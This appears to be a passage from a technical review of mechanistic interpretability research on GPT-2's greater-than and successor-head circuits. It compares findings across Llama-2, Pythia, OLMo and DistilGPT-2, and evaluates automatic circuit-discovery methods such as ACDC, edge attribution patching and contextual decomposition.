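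The same head belongs to the greater-than circuit, where it supplies the start year to MLP 9 and also affects the logits directly. The direct effect could help because of the head's greater-than bias. For the input "78", its three highest-scoring tokens are "79", "80" and "81", all valid endings for a war that began in a year ending in 78. In the year task, the head may therefore do what it does in a list, which is to attend to the latest number and write numbers that come after it.

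This result is in some tension with Hanna and colleagues' finding that the circuit's heads mostly promote YY itself. The head also copies, since the input number was among its top five tokens 59% of the time. The methods also differ. Lan and colleagues passed an early representation of each number through the head's weights, while Hanna and colleagues examined outputs on actual year prompts and published heatmaps for only two heads, neither of them a9.h1. Patching a9.h1's direct path to the logits on year prompts and recording the change for each ending separately would show which years the head promotes on those prompts.

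The average cutoff sharpness of GPT-2's answers is only 6%, so the next year does not dominate them. Either the successor signal from a9.h1 must be weak compared with the MLPs' broader boost to later years, or the MLPs must spread that signal over many year endings.

The greater-than circuit overlaps only partly with the three sequence circuits. Four of its seven heads are in at least one of them. Heads a9.h1 and a8.h8 are in all three, a8.h11 is only in the circuit for number words, and a7.h10 is only in the one for months. All seven greater-than heads are in layers 5 to 9, where 17 of the 60 heads belong to at least one sequence circuit, so seven heads picked at random from these layers would include about two of the 17. The actual overlap of four heads is not much larger. Lan and colleagues also looked at greater-than prompts, decreasing sequences and the alphabet, and found more differences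 from their three main tasks than similarities.

The double role also appears outside GPT-2. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues followed the year task through the training of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024). They searched for a circuit at each saved checkpoint and measured how strongly its heads behaved like successor heads. This behaviour appeared at about the same time as the ability to favour later years, after a few billion of the 300 billion training tokens.

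Later in training, the successor behaviour weakened but performance on the year task did not. Tigges and colleagues suggest that fewer heads may have shown the behaviour, each with a greater effect on the output. Successor heads might instead help a model learn the year task early in training, with MLPs contributing more later. In either case, the heads appearing at the same time as the ability is only weak evidence that they cause it, because many components form during the same period of training.

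### Does the head or the MLP find the next item?

According to Gould and colleagues, the attention head increments the sequence item, since its weights alone turn "Monday" into "Tuesday". Lan and colleagues think that in GPT-2, MLP 9 does most of the incrementing, and that a9.h1 may only strengthen the result or serve as a backup.

They applied the logit lens to the stream after each layer. On 99.7% of the numeral prompts, the top token after layer 8 was still the last item of the sequence, and after layer 9 it was the next one. The same switch occurred on 91% of the prompts with number words and 97% of those with months. A typical prompt, whose last item was "5", gave these results:

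| After layer | Three highest-scoring tokens |
|---|---|
| 7 | 3, 5, 2 |
| 8 | 5, 6, 4 |
| 9 | 6, 5, 7 |
| 10 | 6, 7, 8 |

The switch could be due to either MLP 9 or a9.h1, which runs just before it in the same layer, because there is only one reading per layer. The correct answer was also already in second place after layer 8, so layer 9 doesn't produce it alone. A reading between layer 9's heads and its MLP would be much more informative.

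The ablations are stronger evidence for the MLP. On numerals, removing MLP 9 from the full model cut performance by 71%, while removing a9.h1 cut it by only 9%. If MLP 9 merely amplified the head's answer, the two losses should be more similar, unless other heads can replace a9.h1. But MLP 9 could be necessary without doing the incrementing. On the year task, it promotes all years above the start year. It could do something similar here, promoting every item above the last one, while a9.h1 and other components boost the nearest. Lan and colleagues' measure would not distinguish this from promoting only the next item, because it compares the next item only with the last one. The tokens after layer 10 in the example, "6", "7" and "8", would fit this explanation.

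Given the month "August", a9.h1's top tokens are two versions of "eighth", followed by "ninth", rather than "September". In 31% of cases, it put the rank of the following month among its top five tokens, which no other head did. By this measure a9.h1 is not a successor head for months, yet removing it from the full model reduced performance on months by 44%, a far larger drop than on numerals. If the head finds the position of the next month but not its name, a later component has to turn "ninth" into "September". MLP 9 is the obvious candidate because it reads the residual stream immediately after a9.h1 has written to it.

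Both accounts would then be partly right: the head would move to the next position and the MLP would choose the word. That would also explain why removing MLP 9 hurts predictions of number words and months more than numerals. But the head might instead help by lowering the score of "August", which would improve the same measure. Path patching from a9.h1 to MLP 9 on month prompts would distinguish these explanations.

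### Llama-2-7B

Lan and colleagues repeated the search in Llama-2-7B, a 2023 model from Meta with 1,024 attention heads. To save computing time, they went through the layers only once, and their prompts contained nothing but sequence items. Three heads stood out:

| Head | Numerals | Number words | Months | Likely counterpart in GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a5.h25 | 29% | 21% | 13% | a4.h4, which detects items in order |
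| a16.h0 | 27% | 14% | 14% | unclear |
| a20.h17 | 57% | 40% | 27% | a9.h1, the successor head |

The percentages show how much performance drops when the head is removed from the circuit for that task. Head a20.h17 attends strongly to the latest item and has a successor score of 33%, compared with an average of 0.5% for all heads. That is well below the 87% for GPT-2's a9.h1, but only 12 of Llama's heads put the next item among their top tokens. Llama needed most of its 32 MLPs to continue sequences, so no single one corresponds to GPT-2's MLP 9.

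To see what else these components do, Lan and colleagues set all the attention heads in a sequence circuit to zero, about 80 to 90 at a time, and counted how many of 50 prompts the model then got wrong. As a control, they removed 50 random sets of 100 heads.

| Prompts | Numeral heads removed | Number-word heads removed | Month heads removed | 100 random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps of 1 | 96% | 100% | 98% | 3% |
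| Steps of 2 | 96% | 100% | 100% | 8% |
| Steps of 3 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 28% |
| Steps of 10 | 96% | 100% | 100% | 4% |
| Steps of 100 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 8% |
| Two-digit addition | 98% | 100% | 100% | 33% |
| Two-digit subtraction | 96% | 92% | 94% | 20% |
| One-digit addition | 62% | 46% | 92% | 16% |
| One-digit subtraction | 72% | 46% | 74% | 12% |

Removing the circuits broke 92% to 100% of the sequences and two-digit sums, while removing random heads broke 3% to 33%. Lan and colleagues conclude that sequences and arithmetic share circuits. But the search selected heads that the model depends on, and some of these probably do general work, such as tracking positions or recognising repeated patterns. Random sets contain fewer such heads, which might explain the large difference. A better control would be to test the effect of removing the circuits on an unrelated task of similar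 difficulty, or to remove random heads from the same layers. One-digit sums also broke less often, although they are arithmetic too.

When asked to list the months, the model stopped at June if its numeral heads were ablated. With its month heads ablated instead, it repeated "February" and "August" and left out several other months. It still wrote about the right subject in both cases, which suggests that ablation did not break it completely, but this evidence comes from a single prompt.

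Experiments that removed only the three heads in the first table are more specific, and their effects are much smaller. On 43 questions about what month it will be after a given number of months, removing these heads made 37% of previously correct answers wrong, compared with 13% for three random heads. On 41 questions about dates, the figures were 24% and 9%. In one of the month questions, the intact model answered that nine months after August is May, while the ablated model answered November. These heads therefore seem to contribute to reasoning about months and dates outside lists, though most correct answers stayed correct without them.

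### Attention patterns in Pythia, OLMo and OLMoE

Xu's 2026 comparison of Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B suggests that successor heads cannot be recognised by where they attend, despite the resemblance between a9.h1 and a20.h17. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which splits each MLP into 64 smaller ones and uses only eight of them for any token. The models correctly continued between 76% and 81% of 118 test sequences, each made up of five days, months, ordinal words or numbers.

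Xu assumed that a successor head at the last item attends to that item itself, and selected the five heads in each model that did so most strongly relative to other positions. The table gives the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, from removing them. Previous-token heads attend to the token immediately before their own.

| Model | Attention of the top head | Five selected heads removed | Five random heads from the same layers removed | Previous-token heads removed |
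|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 91% to the previous item, 7% to the last | 38 | 21 ± 30 | 28 |
| OLMo 1B | 98% to the last item | 81 | 58 ± 18 | not given |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 95% to the last item | 2 | 21 ± 32 | 58 |

In Pythia, the top candidate looks more like a previous-token head than a successor head. In OLMo, all five candidates are in layer 0, where removing almost any five heads does great damage, so the large drop is weak evidence that these heads handle succession. In OLMoE, removing the selected heads has little effect. Xu concludes that the attention signature of successor heads depends on the model, and warns that the random control is weak for heads in layer 0.

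The conclusion holds for attention patterns but not necessarily for successor heads, because Xu never measured the selected heads' output. Gould and colleagues define successor heads entirely by their output. Their definition also starts from a token that MLP 0 has processed, and a head in layer 0 cannot read the output of MLP 0. Where a successor head attends also depends on the prompt. In a bare list, the latest item is at the last position, so the head attends to its own position. In Lan and colleagues' prompts, the last word is "in", so a9.h1 has to attend back to the last month or number. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026), a study of how models count, labels a local attention pattern "successor-like" without assuming that the heads increment anything.

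Calculating the successor score of every head in Xu's three models would show whether those models have successor heads that this selection missed. OLMoE would be the most interesting case because its accuracy fell by 58 points without its previous-token heads, which may carry information about earlier items to a successor head in a later layer.

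## Which prompts and models use the circuit

The head a9.h1 helps with both lists and year spans, but one shared head does not show that the whole greater-than circuit works outside the sentence template used to find it. To test this, Hanna and colleagues gave GPT-2 other prompts that contain one number and should be completed with another. They reran path patching on these prompts to see which components mattered, then repeated the sufficiency test and calculated how much of GPT-2's usual probability difference the circuit kept.

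### Three prompts that call for a later number

| Prompt | Share of the probability difference that the circuit keeps |
|---|---|
| "The [noun] lasted from the year XXYY to the year XX" (the original task) | 89% |
| "The [noun] started in the year 17YY and ended in the year 17" | 98.8% |
| "The price of that [luxury good] ranges from $ 17YY to $ 17" | 88.9% |
| "1599, 1607, 1633, 1679, 17YY, 17" | 67.8% |
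| The same list, with MLP 7 and two more heads added to the circuit | 90.3% |

The "started and ended" prompt is the closest to the original because it only rewords a sentence about the same kind of event. The circuit does better on it than on the prompts used to find the circuit. A gap of ten points between two prompts therefore need not mean that GPT-2 uses different components for them. The components outside the circuit, which receive 01 in this test, may reduce performance less on one prompt than on the other.

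Prices are a better test because they involve neither dates nor events. The 20 goods include a necklace, a fridge and a painting. GPT-2 is less reliable on these prompts, with a probability difference of 75% compared with about 90% on the others, but the circuit still explains 88.9% of its behaviour, nearly as much as on the original task. (An appendix instead puts this share above 90%.) However, the price still begins with 17, and in ordinary text the tokens [17][32] probably refer most often to a year. A price such as $2632 would better test whether the circuit handles numbers in general.

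GPT-2 needs more than the original circuit to complete the rising list. Path patching showed that MLP 8 also relies on MLP 7 for this prompt, and that MLP 7 relies on a7.h11 and a6.h1. Lan and colleagues found a7.h11 in their circuits for continuing sequences, where it carries information about earlier items to the last position. It makes sense that the model would use this head for a list of years but not for a sentence with only one earlier year.

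An earlier version of the paper gave lower figures for the same list, 52.7% with the original circuit and 82.8% with the additions. Its second prompt was "The [noun] happened in 17YY. Some years later, it is now the year 17" instead of the one about prices. In both versions, the original circuit is not enough for the list, and the three extra components make up most of the shortfall.

In all these prompts, the first two digits appear again at the end, the last number before them is the one the answer must exceed, and the answer is a single two-digit token. Hanna and colleagues say their sample of tasks is too small to show that GPT-2 uses this circuit for every greater-than comparison.

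### Prompts that trigger the circuit wrongly

If a war ended in 1732, it cannot have started in 1740. But when the prompt is "The war ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17", GPT-2 still favours endings above 32. It makes the same mistake with "The [noun] lasted from the year 7YY BC to the year 7", where years should count down. (A larger number would be possible if "AD" followed it, but the event would then have lasted at least 1,400 years.)

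The greater-than circuit is responsible for both errors. It preserves more than 90% of GPT-2's behaviour on each prompt, and replacing its components' input with 01 improves the answers. This improvement would be expected if the circuit does the same thing here as on the original task. Given 32, it promotes endings from 33 upwards, which are all wrong for the reversed prompt, while given 01 it promotes endings from 02 upwards, some of which are right.

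These errors show that the circuit does not respond properly to the words "ended" and "started". To answer correctly, GPT-2 would need a component that detects these words and either reverses the comparison or stops the circuit from contributing. It may have components that respond to these words, but any effect they have is too weak to change the answer.

GPT-2 also tends to continue random lists upwards. Hanna and colleagues made lists of four-digit numbers that share their first two digits and have random last two digits. After a short list, GPT-2 mostly produces numbers above the last one. The share of lower numbers rises smoothly with the length of the list and reaches 50% by 20 items. Random endings would also fall below the last number about half the time on average, so at that length GPT-2 no longer tends to go upwards.

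The circuit also underlies this behaviour, which Hanna and colleagues take as another sign that GPT-2 is bad at recognising when greater-than applies. That seems harsh for the shortest lists, because writers usually put years in order, so a higher number is a sensible guess after "1715, 1748, 17". Ten unordered numbers are much better evidence that a list has no order, but GPT-2 is slow to adjust.

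They do not explain how the preference fades. The circuit's heads might spread their attention over more numbers as the list grows, so the MLPs receive a mixture of years with no clear boundary. Other components might instead detect that the list is unordered and counteract the circuit. A simple first check would be to measure the heads' attention to the last number at different list lengths.

### Prompts that GPT-2 handles without the circuit

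On three further prompts, GPT-2 fails in other ways:

| Prompt | Right continuation | What GPT-2 favours |
|---|---|---|
| "17YY is smaller than 17" | Any number above YY | Always YY |
| "1799, 1753, 1733, 1701, 16YY, 16" | A number below YY | Numbers on both sides of YY, about equally |
| "1695, 1697, 1699, 1701, 1703, 17" | 05 | Often 04, the next number |

The "smaller than" prompt is the most surprising failure, because the greater-than circuit could solve it, but GPT-2 copies the number instead. An induction head, a common type of attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies whatever came after it, might explain this. In "1732 is smaller than 17", the last token, "17", appeared once before, followed by "32". But the year task has the same repetition, and GPT-2 doesn't just copy there, so something must make copying stronger in the "smaller than" prompt.

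GPT-2 responds to the direction of a list to some extent. It favours higher numbers after a rising list but doesn't clearly favour either direction after a falling one. It seems to detect that the usual pattern doesn't apply, but it has no equally good mechanism for continuing downwards.

Hanna and colleagues report that GPT-2 uses entirely different heads and MLPs for these prompts. They publish only the model's output probabilities for them, not path patching results, so it is hard to judge how complete the separation is. The successor head a9.h1 probably plays some part in the third prompt, where GPT-2 often gives the next number by mistake.

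### Memorisation or a general comparison?

These results bear on whether GPT-2 has memorised its answers or learned what "greater" means. There are at least three possibilities. GPT-2 could have memorised typical sentences about wars and dynasties. It could have stored which numbers come after each two-digit number, and look this up whenever the context seems to require it. Or it could have a general mechanism that computes which of two numbers is larger and makes the result available for whatever the sentence requires.

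The year task alone can't show whether GPT-2 uses a complete table of later numbers or actually compares the numbers, because both methods give the same answers for every start year. With toy networks, researchers can leave some number pairs out of the training data and test the network on those. GPT-2 has only 100 two-digit tokens, all of them common in ordinary text, so there are no unfamiliar ones to test. The evidence has to come from other prompts and from inside the model.

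| Result | Memorised sentences | Stored table of later numbers | General comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| One circuit serves events, prices and rising lists | Does not fit | Fits | Fits |
| GPT-2 favours later numbers after "ended in 17YY and started in" | Fits poorly | Fits | Does not fit |
| GPT-2 gives YY after "17YY is smaller than" | Fits poorly | Fits | Does not fit |
| MLP 10's neurons and features each cover many start years | Does not fit | Fits if neighbouring numbers share entries | Fits |

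The first row rules out the simplest form of memorisation, in which GPT-2 learns each answer separately. The model is unlikely to have seen enough sentences about the price range of a sculpture to do that, and the same components respond to this prompt as to prompts about wars.

The failures on "less than" are some evidence against a general comparison, but they are not decisive. GPT-2 could compare the two numbers correctly and still fail because of the parts that interpret "ended" and "started". However, none of the tests found a prompt where GPT-2 reliably favours smaller numbers, so even if the comparison itself is general, GPT-2 appears to use it in only one direction.

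GPT-2 also seems unlikely to use a table with a separate entry for every start year. The neurons and transcoder features of MLP 10 follow broad, overlapping patterns, so the model treats neighbouring start years similarly. The results best fit a stored order of the two-digit numbers that several kinds of prompt can activate, but only in the upward direction. Hanna and colleagues take a similar view, placing the mechanism somewhere between memorisation and generalisation.

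The first version of the abstract called the mechanism general. The later version drops that word but keeps the claim that the mechanism "activates across diverse contexts". The later wording is more accurate because the circuit activates in many contexts, including some where it shouldn't.

Hanna and colleagues suspect that GPT-2's size and training text explain why it handles greater-than better than less-than. Rising numbers are common in text, so learning greater-than helps the model predict it. A small model may then lack the capacity for a rarer operation such as less-than, and reusing one circuit for several prompts takes less capacity than learning several. They did not test this, but the three larger sizes of GPT-2 would allow a direct test because they share the small model's tokeniser and training text. If capacity is the problem, the larger models should make fewer mistakes on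 the reversed prompts. Errors that persist at every size would more likely come from the lack of descending examples in the training text.

### A model with half the layers

DistilGPT-2 is a 2019 model with about 82 million parameters and six layers, compared with GPT-2's twelve. Its developers made it by distillation, training a small "student" model to reproduce the output probabilities of a larger "teacher", GPT-2. The student started with a copy of every other layer of the teacher. In their 2026 replication, Faumi and Sumanathilaka compared the two models on the year task and on the name task that Wang and colleagues studied in GPT-2.

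| Measure | GPT-2 | DistilGPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability on later years | 85.5% | 75.0% |
| Accuracy on the year task | 94.0% | 87.3% |
| Accuracy on the name task | 94.8% | 35.2% |
| Perplexity on short stories (lower is better) | 11.54 | 17.55 |

The student therefore keeps 87.7% of the teacher's probability on later years, although its general predictions are clearly worse. This percentage compares two complete models, so it is unrelated to the 89% that the circuit keeps within GPT-2. On the name task, the student does worse than guessing randomly between the two names, because it tends to choose the one that appears twice.

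In DistilGPT-2, the largest direct contributions to later years come from MLP 4, a4.h1 and MLP 5, rather than from a9.h1, MLP 9 and MLP 10 as in its teacher, GPT-2. The attention pattern of the student's a4.h1 closely matches that of the teacher's a9.h1, with an average correlation of 0.945 and a median of 0.981. Faumi and Sumanathilaka conclude that distillation moved the comparison from layer 9 of the teacher to layer 4 of the student.

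A simpler explanation is that the student inherited the head from the teacher. Both are head 1 in their layer, and the teacher's layer 9 corresponds to the student's layer 4 by relative depth. If layer 9 was one of the copied layers, a4.h1 began as an exact copy of a9.h1, and training only had to preserve it. Comparing the two heads' weights would show whether this happened.

Inheritance can't fully explain the student's performance. The student started with copies of only every other layer, so it can't have inherited both MLP 9 and MLP 10. It still does the task fairly well, which fits the earlier finding that these MLPs do overlapping work. Distillation may also have trained the remaining MLPs to take over what was missing.

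#### How good the match is

The attention correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because two heads that both attend heavily to the first token, as GPT-2's heads often do, will have similar patterns whatever else they do. In the name task, one student head had an attention correlation of 0.78 with a head that GPT-2 uses to produce the right name, but the student head did not pick out that name. Faumi and Sumanathilaka note in that case that similar attention does not show that a function has survived.

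In five example prompts, a4.h1's attention weight on the start year is 0.871 for 1804 and between 0.09 and 0.24 for the other four. All five start years end in 02 to 06, so nearly every two-digit ending for the second year is correct. Examples from the middle and end of the century would give better evidence of whether the student uses the year in the same way.

The study also tests a different set of heads from the circuit that Hanna and colleagues described. It presents the greater-than circuit as six heads, with a0.h1 and a1.h5 encoding the year and heads in layers 9 to 11 doing the comparison. In the original study, the MLPs do the comparison, a0.h1 belongs only to the extended circuit, and a1.h5 doesn't appear. Lan and colleagues found both a0.h1 and a1.h5 in their sequence circuits, so these heads may still matter for numbers.

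Replacing the two early heads' outputs on corrupted prompts with their outputs on the correct prompts restored much of the performance in both models. Head a0.h1 restored 61% of the full gap in GPT-2 and 52% in DistilGPT-2, and a1.h5 restored 56% and 47%. The comparison for a1.h5 is hard to interpret because the two heads with that label probably have different origins. By relative depth, layer 1 of DistilGPT-2 corresponds to layer 2 of GPT-2.

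Faumi and Sumanathilaka acknowledge they did not verify the full causal path from the start year to the answer. A logit-lens heatmap of the student's MLPs 4 and 5 would be a useful next step. If these MLPs do the same job as MLPs 9 and 10, the endings they promote should begin just above the start year and rise as the start year rises.

#### Why the name task fails

Faumi and Sumanathilaka suggest that a circuit survives distillation if its essential steps fit into the student's layers. The name task depends on a longer chain of attention heads. Some heads detect that a name has appeared twice, others use that signal to steer attention away from the repeated name, and a last group copies the remaining name. If the student lacks one of these steps, the later heads attend to the wrong position. The year task needs fewer linked steps, because the heads only have to find the start year and pass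 it to the MLPs. This explanation is reasonable, but as they acknowledge, two circuits in one pair of models cannot establish a general rule.

### When the behaviour appears in training

Pythia is well suited to studying how a circuit develops during training because EleutherAI released 154 checkpoints for each model, from before training to the final step, 143,000. *Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) used them mainly to study the name task, but also tested the year task in the models with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters.

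Accuracy is the share of prompts on which the probability difference is positive. A model that ignores the start year and spreads its probability evenly over all two-digit endings would score about 50%. At step 1,000, accuracy was 32.0% for the smallest model, 55.3% for the middle one and 26.7% for the largest. The smallest and largest models therefore favoured the wrong side of the start year more often than chance would predict.

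Dahiya and Blondin tested whether the start year itself causes this. They took a second prompt with the same event but a different start year, copied the residual stream at its YY position into the original prompt across several early layers, and measured how the probability difference changed.

| Model | Change at step 1,000 | Change at the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | +0.082 | -0.737 |
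| Pythia 410M | +0.097 | -0.667 |
| Pythia 1B | +0.319 | -0.733 |

At the end of training, giving the model the wrong year makes its answers much worse, as expected if it relies on the year. Early in training, the wrong year improves the answers. All 95% intervals exclude zero, though the smallest model's interval at step 1,000 (0.017 to 0.148) only just does.

Copying would explain the early result. If the model, early in training, tends to repeat the start year, it would predict 23 for a war that began in 1723, which counts as wrong. A replacement from a prompt about 1760 would make it predict 60, which is right. A replacement from 1710 would make it predict 10, which is no better than 23. Averaged over many prompts, replacing the year would help.

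A general preference for small numbers could also produce the low accuracy, since small numbers are wrong for most start years. But it could not explain why changing the start year matters. The second test is therefore evidence for copying, or at least for some harmful use of the start year.

On the name task, Dahiya and Blondin have direct evidence that copying comes first. Early in training, a group of heads promotes the repeated name, and when they changed the name these heads read, the heads promoted the new name instead. Heads that suppress the repeated name become effective only later. Dahiya and Blondin did not run these experiments on the year task. Measuring the probability that the early models give to YY itself would be an easy way to check the explanation.

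If this is right, the order of development would fit the finished circuit in GPT-2, where the attention heads still mostly promote YY and the MLPs promote later years. Heads that pass on the start year could form first and cause wrong answers until the MLPs learn to use their signal. But Pythia and GPT-2 are different models, and the experiment did not examine heads and MLPs separately.

The reversal does not occur on every task. When Dahiya and Blondin ran a similar test on subject-verb agreement, replacing the state of a distracting noun improved the answers by 0.020 early in training and by 0.022 at the end, so the method alone does not produce the reversal.

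Two checkpoints cannot show when the model's use of the start year switches from hurting to helping its performance on the year task. But the timing is consistent with the study by Tigges and colleagues, in which the ability appeared after a few billion training tokens. Step 1,000 is at about 2.1 billion tokens, just before that change or at its start.

### Larger and newer models

Similar behaviour in a larger model is only weak evidence for a similar circuit. By the end of training, the three Pythia models in the 2026 study all depend heavily on the start year, to about the same degree. But the test replaced the residual stream at the YY position, which affects every component that reads from it, so it doesn't show which heads carry the year or whether late MLPs make the comparison.

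The largest Pythia model that Tigges and colleagues searched has 2.8 billion parameters, which is small compared with the leading models of 2026. The same circuit is also hard to test in newer models because of their tokenisers. If a tokeniser splits numbers into single digits, the model has to complete "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" in two steps. The first new digit must be 3 or higher. If it is 3, the second must be greater than 2; otherwise, any second digit will do.

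A model that predicts a two-digit number one digit at a time has to compare the tens digits first and then decide whether the units matter. GPT-2's circuit makes a single comparison between whole two-digit tokens at one position, so it could not carry over unchanged. Researchers would have to trace the circuit separately for each digit and check whether the second prediction depends correctly on the first.

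## Automatic circuit discovery and how far the circuits can be trusted

Hanna and colleagues chose by hand which paths to patch and which effects were large enough to keep. Choosing by hand takes too long for a model with thousands of heads, so other researchers have written programs to do the search. The year task is a convenient test for these programs because the dataset is public, the model is small, and people had already worked out the circuit. It is now one of three standard tests, along with the name task and a task in which a four-layer model fills in the documentation of Python functions.

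The usual test treats the manual circuit as correct. The program ranks GPT-2's heads by importance, and the researcher moves a cutoff down the ranking, recording the shares of manual heads and of all other heads above it. The area under the resulting curve (ROC AUC) is the probability that a random manual head ranks above a random other head. A perfect ranking scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. A high score is less impressive than it looks when the circuit is small. With eight manual heads and 136 others, a score of 0.97 still means that about four other heads rank above the average manual head.

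Researchers also disagree about which heads belong in the manual circuit used to score automatic methods. The original paper lists seven. Hsu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers Using Contextual Decomposition*, use eight, adding a6.h1, which appears on the poster. O'Neill and Bui (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models*, count nine. A method that ranks a6.h1 low scores worse against the eight-head list, although the original paper's own search left that head out. Hsu and colleagues call the manual circuits an imperfect standard, which researchers use because nobody knows the true ones.

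### Removing edges one at a time

Conmy and colleagues introduced ACDC (Automated Circuit Discovery) in 2023. It starts with the whole graph of the model and deletes edges. In GPT-2, each head has separate inputs for its queries, keys and values, so every layer has 36 head inputs. A head in layer *l* can read from the token embedding and from 13 components in each earlier layer, and an MLP can also read from the 12 heads of its own layer. This gives the total number of edges:

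$$\underbrace{\sum_{l=0}^{11} 36\,(1+13l)}_{\text{into heads: } 31{,}320} + \underbrace{\sum_{l=0}^{11} 13\,(1+l)}_{\text{into MLPs: } 1{,}014} + \underbrace{157}_{\text{into the logits}} = 32{,}491$$

The search then goes as follows:

1. Choose a measure of performance, a set of corrupted prompts and a threshold.
2. Begin at the logits. Take one incoming edge and replace what it carries with what it would carry on the corrupted prompt.
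3. If the measure changes by less than the threshold, leave the edge corrupted for the rest of the search. Otherwise restore it.
4. After testing every edge into a component, move to the next earlier component, and stop at the embeddings.

The measure can be the probability difference, but Hsu and colleagues use a version of ACDC based on the Kullback-Leibler divergence, because it did better in earlier tests. This compares the full model's probabilities *p* with the circuit's probabilities *q* over all tokens *t*:

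$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_t p_t \log \frac{p_t}{q_t}$$

The divergence is zero only if the two distributions are identical. A circuit that moves probability from 1733 to 1750 therefore has a higher divergence, even though both years are valid ends for a war that began in 1732 and the probability difference stays the same.

Conmy and colleagues report in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* that on the year task, ACDC kept 68 edges, about 0.2% of the total, and that the manual study had already found all of them. By that standard, ACDC added no false edges. But the result depends on the threshold, since a lower one would have kept more edges.

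ACDC is slow because it has to run the model again for every edge it tests, which takes hours even for GPT-2. Its result can also depend on the order of the tests. Suppose two heads both deliver the start year and either one is enough. Corrupting the first changes the output little, so ACDC removes it, then keeps the second because that head now carries the signal alone. Testing them in the opposite order would have produced a different circuit with the same score.

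### Estimating every edge at once

Edge attribution patching, which Syed, Rager and Conmy introduced later in 2023, avoids the repeated runs. It uses the gradient, which gives the rate at which the measure would change if a component's input changed slightly. Let *h_i* be what component *i* sends on the original prompt, *h̃_i* what it sends on the corrupted one, and *x_j* the input of component *j*. The effect of corrupting the edge from *i* to *j* is then approximately:

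$$s_{ij} \approx (h_i - \tilde{h}_i) \cdot \frac{\partial M}{\partial x_j}$$

The first factor is the change in the signal, and the second is how sensitive the measure *M* is to that change. One run on each prompt provides all the signals, and one backward pass provides all the gradients, so the program can score all 32,491 edges at once. It then keeps the edges with the largest scores.

The formula assumes that the measure changes in a straight line between the two prompts, and the estimate can be badly wrong if it doesn't. Suppose the measure equals an activation *a* until *a* reaches 1 and then stays at 1, and that *a* is 4 on the original prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Real patching would lower the measure from 1 to 0. But the slope at *a* = 4 is zero, so the estimated effect is 4 × 0 = 0, and the program would discard an essential edge.

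Edge attribution patching gives every edge a score of zero when it uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence. At the original prompt, the divergence compares the model's output with itself, so it is at its minimum and its gradient is zero. Because these scores can't rank the edges, the method needs a measure designed for each task.

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov proposed a remedy in 2024, edge attribution patching with integrated gradients, or EAP-IG. It averages the gradient over *m* points on the way from the corrupted prompt to the original one:

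$$s_{ij} \approx (h_i - \tilde{h}_i) \cdot \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \left.\frac{\partial M}{\partial x_j}\right|_{\text{point } k/m}$$

In the example above, five points would lie at *a* = 0.8, 1.6, 2.4, 3.2 and 4. The slope is 1 at the first point and 0 at the others, so the estimate is 4 × 1/5 = 0.8, much closer to the true effect of 1. More points bring it closer still, but each one requires another backward pass.

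Hsu and colleagues report that EAP-IG and the simpler method perform about equally well on the three standard tasks. This result is plausible for year completion because researchers usually score that task by the probability difference, whose gradient is rarely exactly zero.

### Methods that select attention heads

#### Contextual decomposition

The method of Hsu and colleagues needs neither patching nor gradients during the search. It splits a head's output into its average over a set of reference prompts, *γ*, and the deviation from that average, *β*. The program then carries both parts forward through the later layers. At each step it works out how much of the new output comes from *β* alone and assigns the rest to *γ*. A head matters for a set of later components *T* if its deviation is still large when it arrives there:

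$$R(s, T) = \sum_{t \in T} \frac{\lVert \beta_t \rVert_1}{\lVert \gamma_t \rVert_1}$$

The search first looks for heads that affect the output, then for heads that affect those heads, and so on. Finally, it tries deleting each selected head and keeps the deletion if performance improves. Hsu and colleagues describe the equations as free of approximation, and *β* and *γ* do always add up to the model's real activations. But many terms mix the two, and treating all of these as irrelevant is a choice. The score also ignores the direction of an effect, so the search can select heads that hurt performance.

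Across the three standard tasks, the method ranked heads in seconds, and its rankings matched the manually identified heads with an average area under the curve of 0.97. On the year task, edge attribution patching was about as fast and slightly less accurate, while ACDC took far longer without doing better. The best automatic circuit for the year task contains eight of the model's 144 heads (5.5%). Its probability difference is 0.761, compared with 0.768 for the eight manual heads in the same test. Hsu and colleagues report that the manual circuits did better than automatic ones of the same size on all three tasks.

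#### Codes from a sparse autoencoder

O'Neill and Bui train a small sparse autoencoder on the outputs of all the attention heads for ten prompts, five with a right answer and five without. For each head and prompt, they record only the index of the most active feature, which they use as a code. The method selects a head if many of its codes appear only on the prompts with a right answer. The procedure takes under 15 seconds on GPT-2.

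The circuit O'Neill and Bui found for the year task has 29 heads. Their main results table lists 40, but that is the count for the name task. They tested the circuit on 100 prompts by replacing the output of every head outside it with that head's output on a prompt whose start year ends in 01.

| Heads that receive the true start year | Probability difference | Cutoff sharpness |
|---|---|---|
| All 144 | 77.0% | 5.57% |
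| The 29 selected heads | 76.5% | 5.76% |
| The 9 manual heads | 71.3% | 5.50% |
| 29 random heads from outside the circuit | -37.9% | -0.04% |
| None | -40.3% | -0.06% |

The 29 heads almost match the full model, but a much smaller group does nearly as well. If the last row counts as 0% and the first as 100%, the nine manual heads recover 95% of the gap and the 29 heads recover 99.6%, so the extra twenty or so heads add less than five percentage points.

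Several of these extra heads are in layers 10 and 11, where the manual circuit has none. O'Neill and Bui suggest that the method may attribute to heads some of the work done by MLPs, which it doesn't examine. The choice of prompts may contribute too. Their example of a prompt with a right answer is "The AI war lasted from 2024 to 20", and the matching prompt without one ends in "19". The two prompts have the same start year but different final centuries, so a head could stand out because it responds to an impossible century. A late head can also read what earlier layers have computed. Its codes would then differ between the two kinds of prompt even if its output had no effect on the answer, which is also a weakness of probes.

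#### Noise instead of corrupted prompts

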